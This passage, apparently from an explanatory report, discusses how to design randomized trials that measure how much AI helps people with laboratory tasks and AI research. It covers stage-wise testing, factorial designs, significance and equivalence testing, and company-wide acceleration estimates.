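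Researchers can reduce the number by testing each stage of a task separately. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports a 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommends letting participants attempt each stage even if they failed the one before. Suppose a project has three stages, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 30% without AI and 60%, 50% and 40% with it. If success at one stage is unrelated to success at another, 6% of people would complete the project without AI (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3) and 12% with it.

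With 100 people in each group, counting only those who finish the whole project would give a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 5.1 for the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it. Multiplying the success rates for each stage would narrow the interval to about 1.1 to 3.5, but this assumes that success at one stage is unrelated to success at the others. If the same people tend to succeed at every stage, as many as 30% could finish without AI and 40% with it, a ratio of only 1.3. Researchers should therefore have at least some participants attempt the whole project.

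### Building the trial

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners who had run trials in fields including biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and labour. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* summarizes the difficulties that came up repeatedly: AI models change quickly, people differ in how well they use them, and the "no AI" baseline keeps changing. Careful study design can deal with much of this.

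With a budget for 400 participants, researchers might recruit 200 novices and 200 people with laboratory training to measure how much AI helps at each level. Trained people are harder to find and cost more. If researchers use whoever is available, the study may not measure how much AI helps people at the intended skill levels. McCaslin and colleagues note that AI company employees may be more technically skilled than many attackers, and that people with security clearances may know more about the subject.

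The researchers would then randomize access to AI separately within each skill level. This adds almost no work beyond testing people's skills before the trial, and it matters most when a level has few people. If researchers instead assigned each of six experts by coin toss, there would be a 22% chance of at least five landing in the same group. The guidelines recommend this stratified assignment, in small balanced blocks, for trials with fewer than 500 participants. They also recommend measuring beforehand how well people use AI.

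Next, the researchers would randomize training in how to use AI. They should train half of each group, including the group without AI, because lessons on prompting may also teach some biology. Statisticians call this a factorial design, since it tests every combination of the two treatments. With 100 people in each combination, the success rates might be:

| Training | Without AI | With AI | Effect of AI |
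|---|---|---|---|
| Brief instructions | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| 20 hours of practice | 24% | 50% | +26 points |

In this example, AI helps trained people much more than untrained ones, and training alone adds 4 percentage points. If the researchers had trained only the people with AI, they would have compared 50% with 20% and overstated AI's effect on trained people by 4 points.

The factorial design estimates the average effect of AI efficiently because it compares all 200 people with AI to all 200 without it. The average effect here is 18 points, with a standard error of 4.5. The standard error is 6.6 for the effect on trained people and 9 for the 16-point difference between the effects on trained and untrained people. A trial of this size would detect that difference a little over 40% of the time. Researchers who care most about skilled users could train everyone, which would measure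 AI's effect on trained people more precisely but would not show what training adds.

Researchers could also randomize how much participants may use AI, for example by giving half of the AI group ten times as many tokens as the other half. This would show whether a larger allowance helps. A token limit doesn't apply to people without AI, so the comparison would include only half of the participants.

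Each person should attempt several tasks of each type, such as planning, choosing materials and hands-on work, so that the effect of one unusual task is not mistaken for a difference between types. This requires more hours per person and more grading. The researchers should also name in advance the few interactions they intend to test, such as whether the effect of AI varies with skill level or with training. This requires no extra resources, but it prevents them from presenting a surprising subgroup result as confirmed.

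Recording what participants do lets researchers check whether the control group used AI and see where participants went wrong. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving participants devices with monitoring software. They also recommend bonuses for reaching milestones, because real attackers may be highly motivated, but point out that bonuses give participants a reason to cheat. Sharing equipment can mean that participants' results are not independent, because if one person contaminates a laboratory hood, other people's samples may fail too.

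Finally, the researchers should keep the model version fixed so that everyone with AI receives the same treatment. Developers will probably have released a better model by the time the researchers publish. Letting people use several models may bring the trial closer to real use, and McCaslin and colleagues note that people can ask one model to check another's work. But the researchers would then learn little about the model that a developer is deciding whether to release.

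### Other ways to make the comparison

In February 2026, METR listed possible replacements for its trial of open-source developers, including shorter experiments with higher pay, experiments with fixed tasks, and experiments that randomize developers instead of tasks. The table compares these with other options.

| Design | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomize tasks | Compares each person's work with and without AI | People may withhold tasks, and learning carries over between them |
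| Randomize people | Can measure learning over weeks or months | Needs more people, and some will refuse to go without AI |
| Set fixed tasks | People can't choose tasks that suit the condition | The tasks may not resemble real work |
| Run short, well-paid experiments | More people may agree to work without AI | Leaves little time for learning or long projects |
| Introduce AI in random order | Everyone gets access in the end | The comparison ends when the last people get access |
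| Withdraw AI at random times | Works after everyone has adopted it | People may be out of practice without AI |
| Repeat small trials with the same control protocol | Can keep up with new models | Earlier control results may go out of date |

Randomizing people can give much less precise estimates than randomizing tasks. Suppose 50 people do ten tasks each, and the results of any two tasks by the same person have a correlation of 0.3. If each person works either with AI or without it throughout, the 500 tasks provide only as much information as 135 unrelated ones (500 / [1 + 9 × 0.3]). But randomizing tasks is poorly suited to misuse studies, because a novice who learns a technique from AI during one task can still use it in later tasks done without AI.

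Introducing or withdrawing AI at random times works best for jobs people already do, such as programming. It could show how much a company depends on AI. It would not help estimate how many novices could build a weapon, since that isn't ordinary work that researchers can observe.

Repeated small trials are probably the most practical design for assessing misuse risk. Suppose researchers run five rounds, each with 40 people using the latest model and 40 using only the internet. Comparing one round's AI group with all 200 internet-only participants, instead of just that round's 40, reduces the standard error by about 23%.

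This gain requires the rounds to be alike. In Anthropic's protocol trials, people with Opus 4.5 made an average of 5.6 critical errors and people with the newer Opus 4.6 made 6.6, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours of work over four days instead of three. The extra day may have helped, or the difference may be due to chance. Researchers should keep the tasks, time limits, pay and grading the same, and recruit some new control participants each time to check whether performance without AI has changed.

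### Whether to test for significance

The guidelines recommend requiring a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, before researchers treat a novel claim about AI's effects as established. They give three reasons: early studies set precedents, researchers can analyse the same data in many ways, and governments and companies may act on the results. They also cite evidence that when social-science studies are repeated, the effects are typically less than half as large as first estimated. They allow a less strict threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people in each group. The guidelines also recommend that researchers report effect sizes with confidence intervals and describe evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of just significant or not.

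The stricter threshold raises the number of people needed to detect a rise from 5% to 10% from about 430 per group to about 730, which is more than a small laboratory study could include. In the Los Alamos pilot, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had only the internet, and five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it completed all the steps. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without it, and tests confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without it. Even if all five people with AI had succeeded and all five without it had failed, the p-value would have been 0.008, which misses the stricter threshold.

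The Los Alamos researchers conclude that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather collect detailed records of what people do and where they get stuck. In early test runs, for example, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A p-value would not have revealed this error, which also suggested a possible safeguard of having models refuse to explain how to operate certain equipment. The researchers also recommend running a few large trials to find out where AI helps, then turning those situations into benchmarks for testing new models cheaply.

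Their case for description is good, but varied participants and noisy outcomes make chance differences more likely, which is a reason to measure uncertainty. Their rule for choosing a sample size is also doubtful. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest at least 100 people in the AI group, to detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. But the chance of giving up is different from the chance of succeeding, and even if 1% of people would succeed, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one of them.

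The two positions suit different purposes. A claim that AI raises success rates should meet a high standard, because a false alarm could restrict useful research. But a stricter threshold for detecting uplift does nothing to prevent the opposite mistake of declaring a dangerous model safe. A small trial will usually find no significant effect even when AI helps a great deal.

To support a claim of safety, researchers therefore need a separate test, in which they state the largest acceptable uplift and check whether the upper end of the confidence interval is below it. The guidelines recommend considering this method, called equivalence testing, when researchers expect little or no effect. Suppose people succeed 5% of the time without AI, and an increase of 5 percentage points would be unacceptable. If AI truly has no effect, a trial with about 235 people per group would have an 80% chance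 of ruling out an increase that large, using a one-sided 5% test. If AI truly raises the rate to 7%, the trial would need about 770 people per group. When a trial is too small for this test, describing how people succeeded and failed is more useful than reporting whether the result was statistically significant.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Uplift among AI researchers matters because AI could speed up its own development so much that companies and governments no longer have time to assess new risks. Anthropic's policy sets one threshold at AI doubling the pace of AI progress, and another at models that could replace all of the company's research staff.

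For this question, a company's total output matters more than whether one exceptional person succeeds. But Anthropic expects that doubling everyone's productivity would far less than double progress, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns. If progress grows with the square root of research output, for example, doubling output speeds up progress by about 41%, and doubling progress takes four times the output.

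A trial could recruit junior and senior researchers, randomize which model they use, and give them several tasks for each type of research work, including deciding which experiments to run and writing code. The trial's designers would then have to weight the results for each type by its share of the work. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI triples the speed of coding alone, total output rises by only 50%.

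Limited computing power can make even a trial with realistic tasks misleading. Suppose ten researchers share enough computers for 24 experiments a week. Each runs two a week without AI and has time to run four with it. Giving AI to one researcher doubles her output, but giving it to all ten raises the total only from 20 experiments to 24, an increase of 20%. Randomizing teams would help only if each team had its own computing budget.

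METR has said it will also pursue questionnaires, observational data and tests of agents working alone, because developer productivity is an important part of how fast AI research moves. Its fixed-task pilot is a start because it compared two models, so no one had to work without AI. Researchers could link a series of such comparisons by multiplying the results, but the uncertainty would grow with each one. If each of four independent comparisons is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the combined estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 2.25. This method also fails if newer models let people do tasks that they could not do with older ones.

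Anthropic has relied mainly on other evidence. It surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview, and one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its internal measures showed AI had not produced a sustained doubling of progress, but it has kept many of those measures secret. It was also less confident than before that the risk was low, partly because recent models had become too capable for its standard research tests and partly because it saw early signs of acceleration.

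METR's October assessment suggests that Anthropic may be close to its threshold. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, as METR tentatively estimated, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. But METR's range was so wide that Anthropic could be well short of the threshold or already past it. A trial of individual researchers could help explain how AI contributes to the acceleration, but only company-wide data can show whether the pace has doubled.
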